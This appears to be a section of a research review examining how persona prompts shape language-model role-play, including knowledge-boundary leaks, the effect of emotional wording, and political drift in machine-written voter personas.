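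Relevant attributes improved accuracy slightly, as expected. Each additional level of education raised it by 0.7 percentage points, each step closer to the task's own field by 0.2, and each step in specialisation by 0.8. The specialisation result helps separate detail from length, because "expert in history", "expert in ancient history" and "expert in Minoan civilization" are similar in length, but each specifies more about the character than the one before. However, another model wrote these labels after seeing each question, so a narrow label also gives the model a hint about the question's topic, which could account for some of the 0.8 points.

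Accuracy is an odd measure of role-play, since a model playing someone with no education should get more questions wrong. The largest Llama and Gemma models followed the order of the education levels in 51% to 88% of tasks. The smaller ones mostly did not, nor did any of the Qwen models. But sensitivity to irrelevant details did not decline significantly with size. Telling the models which attributes should matter reduced this sensitivity only in those with at least 70 billion parameters.

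A long character profile contains dozens of details irrelevant to any particular question. Their effects might cancel out, or they might accumulate and outweigh those of the relevant details. Luz de Araujo and colleagues can't say which, because they tested one attribute at a time and used exam-style questions instead of conversation in character.

### Why length is a poor measure of density

Many of the words in a persona prompt may not describe the character. Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025), in *Using AI for User Representation*, collected 83 prompts from 27 research articles. The prompts ran from 22 to 309 words, with a median of 66. The prompts in each article typically named four to seven attributes, with an average of 5.48. About half of the attributes were demographic, such as age and occupation, and personality appeared in four articles. Much of the remaining text gave other instructions,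 such as how many personas to produce, how long to make them, and whether to format them as a table or structured data.

Most of these prompts ask a model to write a profile of a typical user for designers, not to play that user. Their attributes are also fields to fill in, and one field, such as "background", can hold many facts. The number of attributes is therefore not directly comparable with the number of facts in a character profile. But it shows that one prompt can be several times as long as another without specifying more about the person.

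Even words that describe the character can repeat what the model would have assumed, as with the PR manager. But a few words can also imply a great deal. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real user requests that gave the model a role and made a second version of each without the role. In one pair, the only difference was the phrase "as a data scientist" in a request for code to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Without the phrase, the model described a generic prediction pipeline. With it, the model dealt with the shortage of positive cases in the data and warned that the usual fluids could harm patients with brain injuries. A judge's score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5.

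That case is hand-picked, but expert depth rose in seven of the eight models tested, all except Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy in following explicit instructions, such as a ban on commas, fell by 17 to 30 percentage points across all eight.

The roles also made the answers longer, which complicates the comparison because a longer answer has more room for both expert detail and invented detail. Ji and colleagues accounted for length in two ways for the Qwen models, whose answers had grown the most. They looked only at pairs of answers with similar lengths, and separately adjusted for length with a regression. The changes below are on a scale from 1 to 5.

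| Effect of adding a role | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.97 | +0.46 | +0.36 |
| Complete, usable procedures | +0.69 | +0.23 | +0.21 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

When the lengths were similar, about half of the gain in expert depth and a third of the gain in usable procedures remained, and the small increase in unsupported specifics, such as made-up citations, disappeared. A separate adjustment for length hardly changed the loss in instruction-following.

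The role itself made the answers longer, so length is a mediator, one of the steps by which the role changes the answer. Length would be a confounder if something else had both made some answers longer and determined which requests included a role. The unadjusted figure estimates what happens when a user adds a role, and the part of it that adjusting for length removes should not be treated as error. The adjusted figure estimates how much of the effect would remain if the role did not also make the answer longer. It depends on stronger assumptions, because pairs that happen to match in length may be unusual in other ways.

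Ji and colleagues compared a short role with no role, so they did not test whether longer persona prompts lead to longer answers. If longer prompts do have this effect, answer length could also raise scores in role-play studies. A model given a full page of description may write more, mention more of the character's life and get a higher fidelity rating, even if each sentence is no more in character. Comparing scores with and without an adjustment for length would show how much length affects them.

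### The same description in different stories

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) keeps the description fixed and varies the task, unlike the comparisons so far. It uses three text-based games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak on an island, a fault in a company's computers, and a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. In each game, the model solves the problem in four stages by reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving around.

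Three models played all the games with ten personas, such as a methodical investigator who reads carefully and a sociable one who starts with conversation. Each persona's description stayed the same in every game. Wang and colleagues say the descriptions are about 80 words long, but those in their appendix are closer to 30.

The story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona in how often the models read, talked and tested. Talking made up 29% of actions in the disease game, 18% in the mansion and 6% in the computer game. The computer game had five characters to talk to instead of seven, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues think the models reproduce associations from their pretraining text, in which medicine involves consultation and computer support involves documentation. They predicted that a fourth game, set in a kitchen, would produce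 more talking than the average of the first three, and it did, at 21% compared with 18%.

The personas did change behaviour within a game. A classifier that looked at a model's actions could identify which of the ten personas the model was playing 32% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. But when the classifier was trained on one game and tested on another, it was right only 10.4% of the time, which suggests that a description's effects generally didn't carry over between games. Rewording a prompt can also change a persona's effects. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, changing one attribute of a persona at a time. After the prompt was reworded, new estimates of the attributes' effects predicted the answers better than estimates from the old wording in all six models they compared.

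Some descriptions shaped behaviour more consistently across games than others. The sociable persona's description includes the phrase "prefers learning through conversation and discussion", which matches the game's option to talk. Wang and colleagues rewrote it without such concrete words, so that the persona valued "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". The new version was about as long and described much the same disposition, but GPT-4o's consistency score across the games fell from 0.22 to 0.01. The score is 1 if a persona departs from each game's average in exactly the same way and around 0 if its departures are unrelated.

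They report this as a 95% drop, which makes the effect sound more certain than it is. Randomly shuffling the persona labels in the main experiment produced scores above 0.33 one time in twenty, so even the original 0.22 was within the range expected by chance. The abstract version also still made the model talk more than average in all three games, with an increase between a fifth and two-fifths as large as the original's. It is also full of academic jargon, which could have changed the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to concreteness. However, the same kind of rewrite lowered another persona's score from 0.86 to 0.37, which is stronger evidence that concrete words matter.

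Words that name actions in the game can't be the whole explanation, however. The description of a persona who skims and trusts first impressions contained none, yet that persona was the second most consistent of the ten. The number of behaviours that stayed distinctive from game to game had almost no correlation with the length of the prompt (0.08) or with how specific human raters thought it was (0.15). With only ten descriptions, a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

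### Which kinds of detail help

The best-supported addition is behavioural rules, which state what the character does and not only what she is like. Wang and colleagues tested an extreme version, a prompt requiring at least 60% of the model's actions to be of one type. The rule raised the share of that action in eight of nine cases, often by a large amount, but the story still had an influence, as the share differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between games. For a conversational character, an equivalent rule might be that she answers questions with questions, or changes the subject when somebody mentions her sister. Such rules seem likely to work better than calling her evasive, but in the experiment the model chose actions from a menu and didn't write dialogue.

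Example dialogue gives the model behaviour to imitate directly. The closest evidence is the experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, but its examples were answers to yes-or-no questions, so it didn't test whether a model can pick up an individual's way of speaking. Character.ai's sheets also include example dialogue, so prior knowledge may not fully explain its better characters.

Backstory seems weaker on its own. Berczi and colleagues found that biographical facts about Voldemort had less effect than a short system prompt. But the facts came without an instruction to play him, and the model almost certainly knew them already. An invented character's history would be new information, so it could have more effect. The full story that guive used included such a history, but it also included dialogue and action, and any of the three could have produced the effect.

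Material from interviews and questionnaires is used mainly in a different line of research, which simulates real people. Kuric and colleagues' specific personas, based partly on participants' own questionnaire answers, did not improve the simulated clicks. Extra context about a person also helped little in HugAgent. An interview with an invented character might still be useful in a prompt, despite these results. A simulation of a real person fails if it gets that person's opinions wrong, and a profile may not contain the information needed to predict them. An invented character has no opinions outside the text that defines her, so the model can fill the gaps in any way that is consistent and avoids stereotype.

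## Which prevails when the description contradicts what the model knows?

A prompt defines an invented character, but it can conflict with what the model has learned about a known one in three ways. The model may have learned things the character couldn't know, such as what a smartphone is. The prompt may place the character partway through a story whose ending the model has learned. Or it may change the character, for example by making Sherlock Holmes gullible. In the first two cases, the model often uses knowledge the character shouldn't have, even when it can correctly say what the character should know. The evidence about altered characters is much more indirect.

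### Shakespeare and the chess prodigy

*CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 40 real and fictional characters, eight from each of five regions: the US and UK together, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. The models played the 20 historical characters and answered questions about things those characters could not have known, either modern concepts or contemporary figures from the same region. Models playing Shakespeare, for example, answered questions about Steve Jobs and Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in the drama *The Queen's Gambit*.

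The models answered three kinds of question, each in a separate run. The boundary-awareness question asks a model playing Shakespeare whether he knows Beth Harmon, and the right answer is no. The boundary-compliance question asks him who taught her to play chess. The five options include the true answer, Mr Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage, but Shakespeare should choose "I cannot answer that question". The knowledge-verification question asks the model, now playing Harmon, who taught her, and the correct answer is Mr Shaibel.

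If the model says that Shakespeare doesn't know Harmon and then picks the custodian, it has recognised the limit of his knowledge without respecting it. It could also have picked the custodian by luck. Han and colleagues therefore count the lapse as a parametric override, meaning that knowledge stored in the model's parameters overrode the role, only if the model gives the same fact when playing Harmon:

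override ratio = (said no, gave the true fact, and gave it again as Harmon) / (said no and gave the true fact)

| Model | Aware of the limit | Declined to answer | Aware but answered: modern concepts | Aware but answered: other figures | Verified overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 18.9% | 65.0% | 78.0% | 47 of 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9% | 45.2% | 4.5% | 87.8% | 510 of 519 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 94.0% | 64.4% | 6.8% | 55.6% | 388 of 388 |
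| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 37.5% | 41.0% | 60.9% | 212 of 243 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 87.8% | 41.1% | 18.0% | 53.3% | 189 of 234 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 59.5% | 18.2% | 30.1% | 51 of 101 |

In every model, lapses despite awareness were more common than lapses where the model had also failed to recognise the limit. Han and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is withholding knowledge. The override ratios support this for most of the models, but they cover only the lapses in which the model gave the true fact. GPT-4o answered 78% of the 732 questions about other figures despite recognising the limit, which is about 571 lapses, and only 60 of those answers were true. Picking at random among the four substantive options would have produced more than twice as many true answers. The prompt told the model to choose what the character would most likely say, so GPT-4o may have chosen answers that sounded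 Shakespearean. Most of its lapses did not leak what it knew about Harmon. The conclusion fits GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash much more clearly, since about 80% and 95% of their lapses gave the true fact.

GPT-5.5 almost never slipped on questions about modern concepts but nearly always did on questions about other figures. Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people and characters are harder to suppress. The form of the questions may also matter. A sample question about what the character does when his smartphone battery dies is obviously absurd, but the one about Harmon's teacher reads like an ordinary quiz question, which a model could easily answer without reference to Shakespeare.

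One result suggests that a model's knowledge doesn't have to override the role. When GPT-4o answered the awareness question first and the compliance question in the same conversation, it declined to answer 80.6% of the questions about other figures, compared with 10.4% in separate runs. The researchers caution that it may just have been staying consistent with its earlier "No", but in either case it mostly stayed within the role once it had explicitly stated the role's limit.

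The character description played little part in this. The prompt introduced Shakespeare as "a renowned English playwright and poet" and gave no dates. The model had to recall when he lived to recognise the limit, and then ignore what it had learned about Harmon, so both sides of the conflict came from pretraining.

If stronger knowledge is harder to suppress, the lapses should be more common for characters the model knows better. The regional averages fit this loosely. Models answered despite awareness 56% of the time for Spanish characters, 49% for American and British ones, 46% for Chinese, 38% for Indonesian and 37% for Korean. The override ratio was highest for the American and British characters, at 91%, and lowest for the Korean ones, at 69%. (These averages follow from the results for each model. Han and colleagues also print a second set that differs by a few points.)

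However, the pattern is not consistent across models. GPT-5.5 lapsed least often with American and British characters, and Qwen3-8B lapsed most often with Korean ones. Each region also had only 16 pairs of characters. Because both characters in a pair came from the same region, even a consistent pattern could not show whether Shakespeare's fame mattered or Harmon's.

### When the forbidden fact is in the prompt

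A prompt can also give the model more information than its character should have. Games and simulations often pass the model a full record of a scene, with notes on who could see or hear each event. The model then has to speak as a character who missed some of those events.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, built 480 scenes of this kind. In one, the model plays an invented volunteer called Mira Sen, and Alex says that the glove is in the church. The prompt marks his remark as inaudible to Mira. A companion then asks her what she found out about the item and its location. Qwen3.5-9B replied, as Mira, that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church.

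A character who guesses could name the right object or place by luck. To subtract such guesses, Zhang gave every scene a twin in which only the hidden fact changes. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. The measure is

net use = share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name the twin's fact

A guess that ignores the hidden fact adds the same amount to both terms across the pair, so it cancels out. In the twin scene, Qwen3.5-9B said that Mira had heard about the broom in the stairwell, so it was clearly using the remark.

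Across 11 open-weight models, net use was 67 percentage points for speech in a language the character didn't understand and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise of the same form, the fact appeared in only 0.3% of replies. As in CHARM, most models could state the limit. When asked out of character whether the character understood the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes. Where models answered correctly, net use was still 68 points.

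The leaked knowledge comes from different places in the two studies, though they look alike. Qwen3.5-9B could not have learned from any training text where Alex thought the glove was. The leak also occurs without prior knowledge of the character. In the 96 scenes with characters invented for the purpose, net use was 75 points for unheard speech, 36 for speech in an unknown language, 61 for unseen actions and 72 for other people's private messages.

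The difference matters because withholding the information reliably stops a leak from the prompt. Zhang replaced each event the character couldn't perceive with whatever she could still observe, such as Alex appearing to put something away. Average net use fell from 61 points to zero, and the characters used permitted facts about as often as before. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leak, but the characters then often failed to mention the part they could have noticed. Withholding can't work for Beth Harmon's chess teacher, because the prompt contains nothing about him until the question asks for him. With a test that only counts forbidden facts in the answers, researchers couldn't tell the two failures apart or see which remedy could work.

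Asking the model to filter the information itself was less dependable. Zhang had models list what the character could perceive before answering, which lowered net use by 65% on average. Some models left the hidden fact off the list and then leaked almost nothing, but others included it.

The wording of the prompt, including the character description, also had large effects. Qwen3.8-27B's leakage of unheard speech was only 9 points in the second set of scenes, which had short character descriptions. Swapping in the character sheet from the first set raised it to 68 points, even though the limit on what the character knows was unchanged. For Gemma-4-31B, the character sheet made almost no difference, but a new layout for the scene information raised net use from zero to about 60. So a persona prompt that improves other aspects of the role might weaken the limits on the character's knowledge,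 and a test with only one prompt format wouldn't reveal this.

Pretraining may still contribute to these leaks, though not by supplying the facts. Zhang points out that fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what characters failed to notice. A model that has learned to continue such stories might write as a narrator who knows everything. Consistent with this, when Zhang asked the models to write the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked nearly as much as in role-play on the same questions (76 and 81 points, compared with 82 and 87).

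Five of the six proprietary models Zhang tested rarely leaked, at 9 points or less in the main conditions. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked at 26 points when the prompt only listed the languages the character spoke, but at 3 points with more reasoning. Comparing these results with GPT-5.5's 87.8% in CHARM doesn't show that the best models can ignore the prompt more easily than their own knowledge, because Zhang tested different models, used free replies instead of multiple-choice questions, and stated the limit in the prompt. Showing that would require testing the same models on both kinds of fact, with the limit stated equally clearly.

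### A character who hasn't reached the end of the story

A prompt can also ask for a character at a certain age or point in the plot. The model knows the character's future but has to play somebody who doesn't. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 10,895 questions, using 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. The prompt gave the character's name, the book and the moment, and told the model not to mention anything that happens later.

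In a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o correctly handled 90% of those about events the character had witnessed, but only 46% of those about the character's future. For example, an answer is wrong if Harry Potter, in his fifth year at school, mentions his marriage to Ginny Weasley.

Ahn and colleagues tried adding relevant passages from the novels to the prompt. When the passages could come from anywhere in the series, GPT-4 Turbo's score on questions about the future fell from 46.5% to 33.5%, so the added text caused new leaks. When the passages came only from before the chosen moment, the score was 50%. The model still failed half the time, presumably because it had already learned the plots in pretraining.

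That explanation may not cover all the remaining failures, because half of the questions about the future included a description of the event. For example, first-year Harry is asked how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to Hogwarts, which happens the following year. A model that answers as if the event had happened may be accepting what the user told it, and it could make the same mistake with an invented character. Questions such as "Who is your wife?" are a better test of prior knowledge because the model has to supply the name. The main results combine the two types.

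Making the limit explicit just before the answer was again the most effective remedy. Ahn and colleagues had the same model first work out where in the series the event occurs. If the event came after the character's point in the story, the prompt warned the model not to answer or mention it. This raised GPT-4o's score on questions about future events from 46% to 94.5%, but raised the small Mistral 7B's only from 44.5% to 55%. The original instruction had already forbidden mention of the future, so GPT-4o's main difficulty seems to have been applying a general rule to a particular event.

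The warnings also lowered GPT-4o's average personality rating slightly, from 6.26 to 6.02 out of 7. A character who says he has no idea what the interviewer means has less chance to show his personality. Ahn and colleagues also noticed that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, seemed to favour answers that revealed too much. A fidelity score based mainly on personality could therefore reward such answers.

TimeChara's models date from 2023 and 2024, so its rates may not apply to current ones. *Concept Incongruence* (2025) tested a sharper limit, the character's death, and found that models playing a dead person failed to decline questions about later years. They also answered less accurately than they did without a role. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations showed that the models did not reliably encode whether the person was dead in a given year, and that role-play shifted how they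 represented time. Suppressing later knowledge is therefore not the only difficulty, because a model that doesn't reliably represent when the character died can't apply the limit consistently.

Playing a character at an earlier point in a story also means matching their behaviour at that point, not just their knowledge. Before the ghosts visit, Ebenezer Scrooge should be mean as well as unaware of them. A model that never mentions the ghosts could still make him too kind, because its knowledge of the story includes how he ends up. For this reason, *ArcANE* (2026) tests behaviour at set points in a story. It notes that earlier tests of this kind covered only factual recall and decisions with fixed answers. *ACTOR* (2026) describes several recent attempts to build a separate profile for each point, including one that links a novel's events by cause and order. Such a profile gives the model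 a description of the earlier character to follow, which may work better than telling it to forget the later one.

### Denied facts inside the model

When a model plays Darwin in 1882, it denies any knowledge of DNA. The role may have changed what the model treats as true, or the model may only be withholding what it still represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly studied the opposite case, false beliefs that Darwin would have held, but they also ran a control with truths that he and the other historical characters would have rejected, such as continental drift.

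If a system prompt made the model treat the truths its character rejected as false, those truths should have scored lower on the truth probes than the ones the character accepted. Instead, they scored 0.21 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The persona prompt lowered the scores of modern truths by 1.73, but it also lowered those of simple, timeless truths by 2.38 and those of absurd falsehoods by 1.99. This shift affected almost everything, so it doesn't suggest that the model had come to regard modern science in particular as false.

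This weakly favours the view that the model is withholding. Sturgeon and colleagues matched the false beliefs by topic, but not the accepted and rejected truths. They also trained the probes on plain text and then applied them to text in a chat format. In a check on ordinary statements, this transfer worked at a late layer of Llama-3.3-70B but fell to chance around layer 30, where they ran the control. A probe that can't tell true from false there would also find no difference. At the later layer, ordinary fine-tuning on answers in character did not clearly lower the probe scores of the rejected truths either. This is some reassurance, but that is a different way of producing the role.

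Elaborate character training seemed to have an effect. It made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before, and probes retrained on the new model scored rejected truths lower than accepted ones. The original probe didn't confirm this. The model's behaviour was still far from that of someone who had never heard of modern science.

The way models back down when challenged also looks more like withholding than a change of belief. In an example from Sturgeon and colleagues, a fine-tuned Darwin backed down about the ether at the first objection but stayed in character, conceding in Victorian prose that he was no physicist and shouldn't have been so certain.

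### Known characters with new traits

When a prompt changes a character's traits, a faithful performance requires the model to replace something it knows about the character, not just leave something out as in the conflicts so far. For example, if the prompt says that Holmes is gullible, the model should make him believe a client's obvious lie, even though the Holmes in its training data would have seen through it.

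Some altered versions of a character already exist in the training text. Berczi and colleagues used a date to evoke the Terminator of the first film, so their prompt selected one of two versions that the model had already learned. That is probably easier than playing a version that nobody has written, and succeeding at it wouldn't show that a description can override the model's prior knowledge.

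As a first estimate, the log-odds account implies that the better known a character is, the stronger a description must be to override what the model knows. Suppose that the name Holmes puts the log-odds of gullible behaviour at −3, a probability of 5%, while an invented detective starts at 0, or 50%. A description that adds 1.5 to both would make the invented detective gullible 82% of the time and Holmes only 18%. The description would have to add 4.5 to get Holmes to 82%.

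However, the description doesn't necessarily add the same amount to both. Writers seldom call Holmes gullible unless they mean to write a gullible Holmes, and parodies and fan fiction often change the original characters. An explicit change to a famous character may therefore be unusually strong evidence about how he will behave in this text. The equation alone doesn't determine which effect is larger, so this has to be measured.

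None of these studies set out to make those measurements, but two contain related cases. Some of TimeChara's questions have a false premise, such as asking first-year Harry how he became a Slytherin when he is in Gryffindor. The model should rely on what it knows and correct the interviewer. GPT-4o scored 65.5% on a mixture of these and ordinary questions about the past, and the main results don't separate the two. Even a perfect score wouldn't show what a model does when the system prompt itself puts Harry in Slytherin. The user has then asked for a different Harry, so the model would be wrong to correct the premise.

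Zhang's exploratory results come closer to testing a real alteration. The first set of scenes used three characters from a game series, and the language analysis separates characters who speak the scene's language in the original from those who don't. The prompt listed each character's languages but left out the scene's language. Compared with a prompt that listed no languages, this changed net use by 1.4 points for characters who speak the language in the original, which is well within chance. For characters who don't speak it, net use fell by 3 to 5 points, depending on how strongly the character's name suggested the language. This pattern would be expected if the prompt had more influence when it agreed with the original. But the differences are tiny, and listing languages did little to stop leaks for any character.

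A better test would describe both Holmes and an invented detective as gullible, then check whether each one says he is gullible and whether he falls for the lie. The results with Shakespeare and Mira suggest that Holmes could readily admit to being gullible and then solve the case anyway. If the invented detective fell for the lie more often, the difference would estimate how much Holmes's name kept the model from following the description. Swapping the names on two complete profiles would be a stricter version of the same test.

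## Are the effects due to the character or to the emotional words that describe it?

Calling Holmes gullible gives the model a fact about him, but it also puts an unflattering word in the prompt. Longer descriptions tend to contain more emotional words, because it is hard to describe a character's temper, griefs and enemies in neutral language. When a detailed prompt changes a model's behaviour more than a sparse one does, the cause could be these words rather than the additional facts.

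Emotional words can't be the whole explanation for the effects of role-play, since GPT-4.1's answers moved a long way towards harm when Berczi and colleagues asked it to play Voldemort without describing him. Such words could matter much more for an invented character, whom the model knows only from the description.

### How the words could change a result

The model might repeat the emotional words in the persona prompt, because language models tend to reuse words from their context. A prompt that contains "malice" makes "malice" more likely in the reply. A judge looking for cruelty may then see it in the reply, even if the character does nothing cruel.

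The words could also set a general mood. A text that begins grimly usually continues grimly, so the model may write a darker reply without reusing any of the prompt's words. The mood could affect the character's choices as well as the tone. For example, a character might refuse to lend money because everything in the story seems likely to go wrong, and this could happen even if the grim words described the weather rather than the character.

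Finally, the emotional words in a prompt could overlap with the wording of the test. If a prompt calls a character anxious and a questionnaire asks whether she often feels anxious, the model can match the words without inferring anything about her. Saim and Jiang's test of emotional labour could have this problem, since its answers mention signs of emotion such as trembling hands and a breaking voice.

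A change of mood is a real change in the model's behaviour that users would notice, but crediting it to the character would be a mistake. An effect that comes from overlap with the test should disappear when a researcher uses a different test. Repetition changes the text that users read but may not change what the character does.

### Two descriptions of Alex

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* pairs its evil description of Alex with a kind one. The kind Alex has a strong ethical compass, helps the people around him, and gives careful advice that prevents harm. The two descriptions are similar in length (54 words for the evil Alex and 49 for the kind one) and in how many emotional or evaluative words they contain. By a rough count, the evil version has eight, including "malice", "wound" and "pain", and the kind version has nine, including "wellbeing", "safety" and "thoughtful".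 Both contain "harm" and "suffering".

A difference in behaviour between the two versions of Alex is therefore unlikely to come from the length of the prompt or the amount of loaded language. However, the valence of the language (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) changes along with the facts, so this comparison can't separate their effects. This is also only one of the five pairs the researchers used for this trait, and the others may have a different balance.

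Some of the loaded words in the evil description are easier to remove than others. "Chillingly" and "unsettling" express the narrator's reaction to Alex, so removing them wouldn't change his character, but "pain" is part of what he does. A plainer version might be: "Alex intends to hurt people. He plans everything he does for that purpose, chooses his words to hurt and enjoys the result." This removes the narrator's horror and keeps the main facts in 22 words, but it is still unpleasant to read because it describes cruelty.

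A persona prompt can also share words with the test. The researchers define evil as seeking to harm or manipulate people, or to make them suffer, out of malice, and the description of the evil Alex uses "harm", "suffering" and "malice". A judge relying on vocabulary could therefore give a high score to a reply that only echoed the prompt, but the judge's instructions say to focus on whether the reply shows the trait, which should reduce this risk.

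One experiment in the same paper suggests that the description's exact words are not essential. The researchers had OLMo-3-7B, a base model, continue texts about the evil and the kind Alex. They averaged the internal activations for each set of continuations and subtracted one average from the other. Steering the model with the resulting direction made its writing more evil on new prompts that contained neither description. But such a direction can include any consistent difference between the two sets of continuations, such as tone.

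They then derived two more directions without the descriptions, one from example dialogues and one from short example stories. The direction from the descriptions raised the average evil score (0 to 100) by 12.8 points, the one from stories by 12.2, and the one from dialogues by 9.9. Phrases such as "quiet malice" are therefore not necessary for this effect. But the examples had to show evil behaviour, so they probably contained unpleasant words of their own. The directions also differed considerably, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), and tone may be one of the differences.

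Descriptions were the most efficient way to get evil continuations. With descriptions, 72% of the generated pairs were coherent and showed the intended traits, compared with 28% for stories and 14% for dialogues. This could be because the descriptions use stronger language, or because they state what Alex is like, while the model has to infer it from the stories and dialogues.

### A million machine-written voters

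Emotional language and detail are even harder to separate when a model writes the descriptions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used six open-weight models to produce about a million personas of Americans, with 1,000 people per state for each type of persona. They then had models vote and answer survey questions as these people. The personas came in four types:

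| Type | Content | Source of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race and state | Census data only |
| Objective tabular | Adds facts such as income, education and occupation | A model chooses from fixed categories |
| Subjective tabular | Adds details such as political affiliation and leisure preferences | A model fills in the fields freely |
| Descriptive | A free narrative about the person | A model writes it from the census data |

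In one simulation of the 2024 presidential election, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them. The simulated result was closest to the real one when the personas contained only census data. As the share of machine-written content grew, the votes moved to the left, until the Democratic candidate won every state, although Donald Trump had won the real election. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted in the same direction, even though the models' training data probably included the results. Li and colleagues also tried several prompts that encouraged neutrality, but none made a substantial difference.

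The drift also appeared outside elections. As personas became more elaborate, they more often chose an expensive environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, rated liberal arts degrees above science and engineering, and preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no real people's answers to these questions, so they could show that the models' choices changed but not how far they were from those of actual Americans. They did compare the models with real people on 500 Pew survey questions, and found that the type of persona affected accuracy more on some topics than on others.

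Li and colleagues also scored the personas with TextBlob, a program that estimates how positive and subjective a text is. Both scores rose as the models wrote more of the content, and the descriptive personas were clearly the most positive. Words such as "love", "proud", "family" and "community" were prominent in the narratives about people in Florida, while words about hardship were missing. They suggest that this positive and emotional language helps explain the skewed answers.

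The emotional words may cause the effects, but this was not tested. From the first type of persona to the last, the amount of detail, the positive sentiment and the share of machine-written text all rose. The last step also replaced a table with prose. Because these changes happened together, the drift can't be attributed to any one of them.

The political content of the personas is a simpler explanation. A sample persona in the paper is a liberal, atheist data analyst in New York whose profile lists his political views as "Democrat". A model that has him vote Democratic is only following the description. If the writing model makes too many people Democrats, the simulated election will move left even if every profile is emotionally flat. The writing model could also shift the result indirectly, by inventing too many graduates or too many people who care about the environment. The drift would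 then come from the mix of people it invents, and the cheerful language might have no effect.

Positive language can describe people of any politics. A woman who loves her church and is proud of the family ranch sounds just as happy as one who loves her bookshop and is proud of her work on climate change, but a model would probably expect them to vote differently. One could therefore give the same voters happier or gloomier descriptions without changing any political clues. If the happier descriptions still moved votes to the left, that would be good evidence that sentiment matters.

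Comparing the four types of persona partly tests whether emotional words cause the drift. Objective tabular personas add details from fixed categories, such as "Bachelor's" or "Service occupations", which carry hardly any emotion. If the votes move left between the meta and objective tabular personas, emotional words can't be the main reason for that shift. Li and colleagues report that the drift grows progressively, which suggests that some of it may happen at this step, although a change in the jobs and degrees the model chooses could still explain it.

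They also had each model answer as the personas that the other models had written, which is a useful check on whether the problem lies in the personas or in the model that plays them. They conclude that the bias is universal rather than specific to one model. But they measured the results with an alignment score of 1 minus the distance between the simulated and actual vote shares, which shows how large an error is but not whether it favours the left. For a state that voted 45% Democratic, simulated shares of 75% and 15% would both score 0.70.

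In an appendix, Li and colleagues report that another model, Yi-34B, leaned substantially to the right in a simulation of the 2020 election. This would be surprising if positive language pushed every model to the left, unless Yi-34B's personas were less positive than the others. The result fits more easily with the idea that models differ in their political assumptions.

The models in the main experiment date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may write less cheerful personas or represent American voters more accurately, so the drift may have changed in size and perhaps in direction.

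### Rewording the instructions in a simulated crowd

Some evidence suggests that wording matters little, although it concerns a different part of the prompt. In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated crowds in which a model controlled each person's feelings and visible behaviour. The prompt sketched the person's personality and described the situation and what the people nearby were doing. The model then reported how the person felt, from −1 (very unpleasant) to 1 (very pleasant), and chose a facial expression, a gesture and a way of moving.

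Before relying on these reactions, Durupinar tested them outside the simulation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reacted to four scenes as a person with low neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, and as a person with high neuroticism. It did this 40 times for each combination, with these average results for pleasantness:

| Scene | Low neuroticism | High neuroticism | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
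| Calm | 0.08 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Alarm | −0.20 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Joy | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.38 |
| Anger | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.30 |

Rewriting the instructions in plain or formal language changed these scores by no more than 0.06. Removing the personality sketch reduced the difference between the two people to less than 0.01.

The experiment confirms that the personality sketch is responsible for the difference between the two people, but it doesn't show that the sketch's wording is unimportant. The new versions reworded only the general instructions about playing a person in a crowd and left the sketch as it was. Plain and formal language also differ more in style than in emotion. When Durupinar removed the sketch, any emotional words in it disappeared along with the facts, so each could have contributed to the difference.

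In the table, the person with high neuroticism felt worse in all four scenes, and even found a celebration slightly unpleasant. This could be a change of mood, since a gloomy description might make anything the model wrote next gloomier. But a neurotic person is by definition prone to feeling bad, so a good portrayal would produce the same result.

In a second, more informative test, Durupinar told the model how the person felt and had it choose their outward behaviour. When the person felt calm, both personalities kept a neutral face and usually strolled. When the person felt panicked, the one with low neuroticism still kept a neutral face, while the other frowned, shielded themselves and moved in agitation. The sketch's effect depended on the situation, as a personality's effect should. If the sketch had only made everything gloomier, some of that gloom should have appeared in the calm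 condition too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because telling the model that the person felt calm could have cancelled a gloomy mood.

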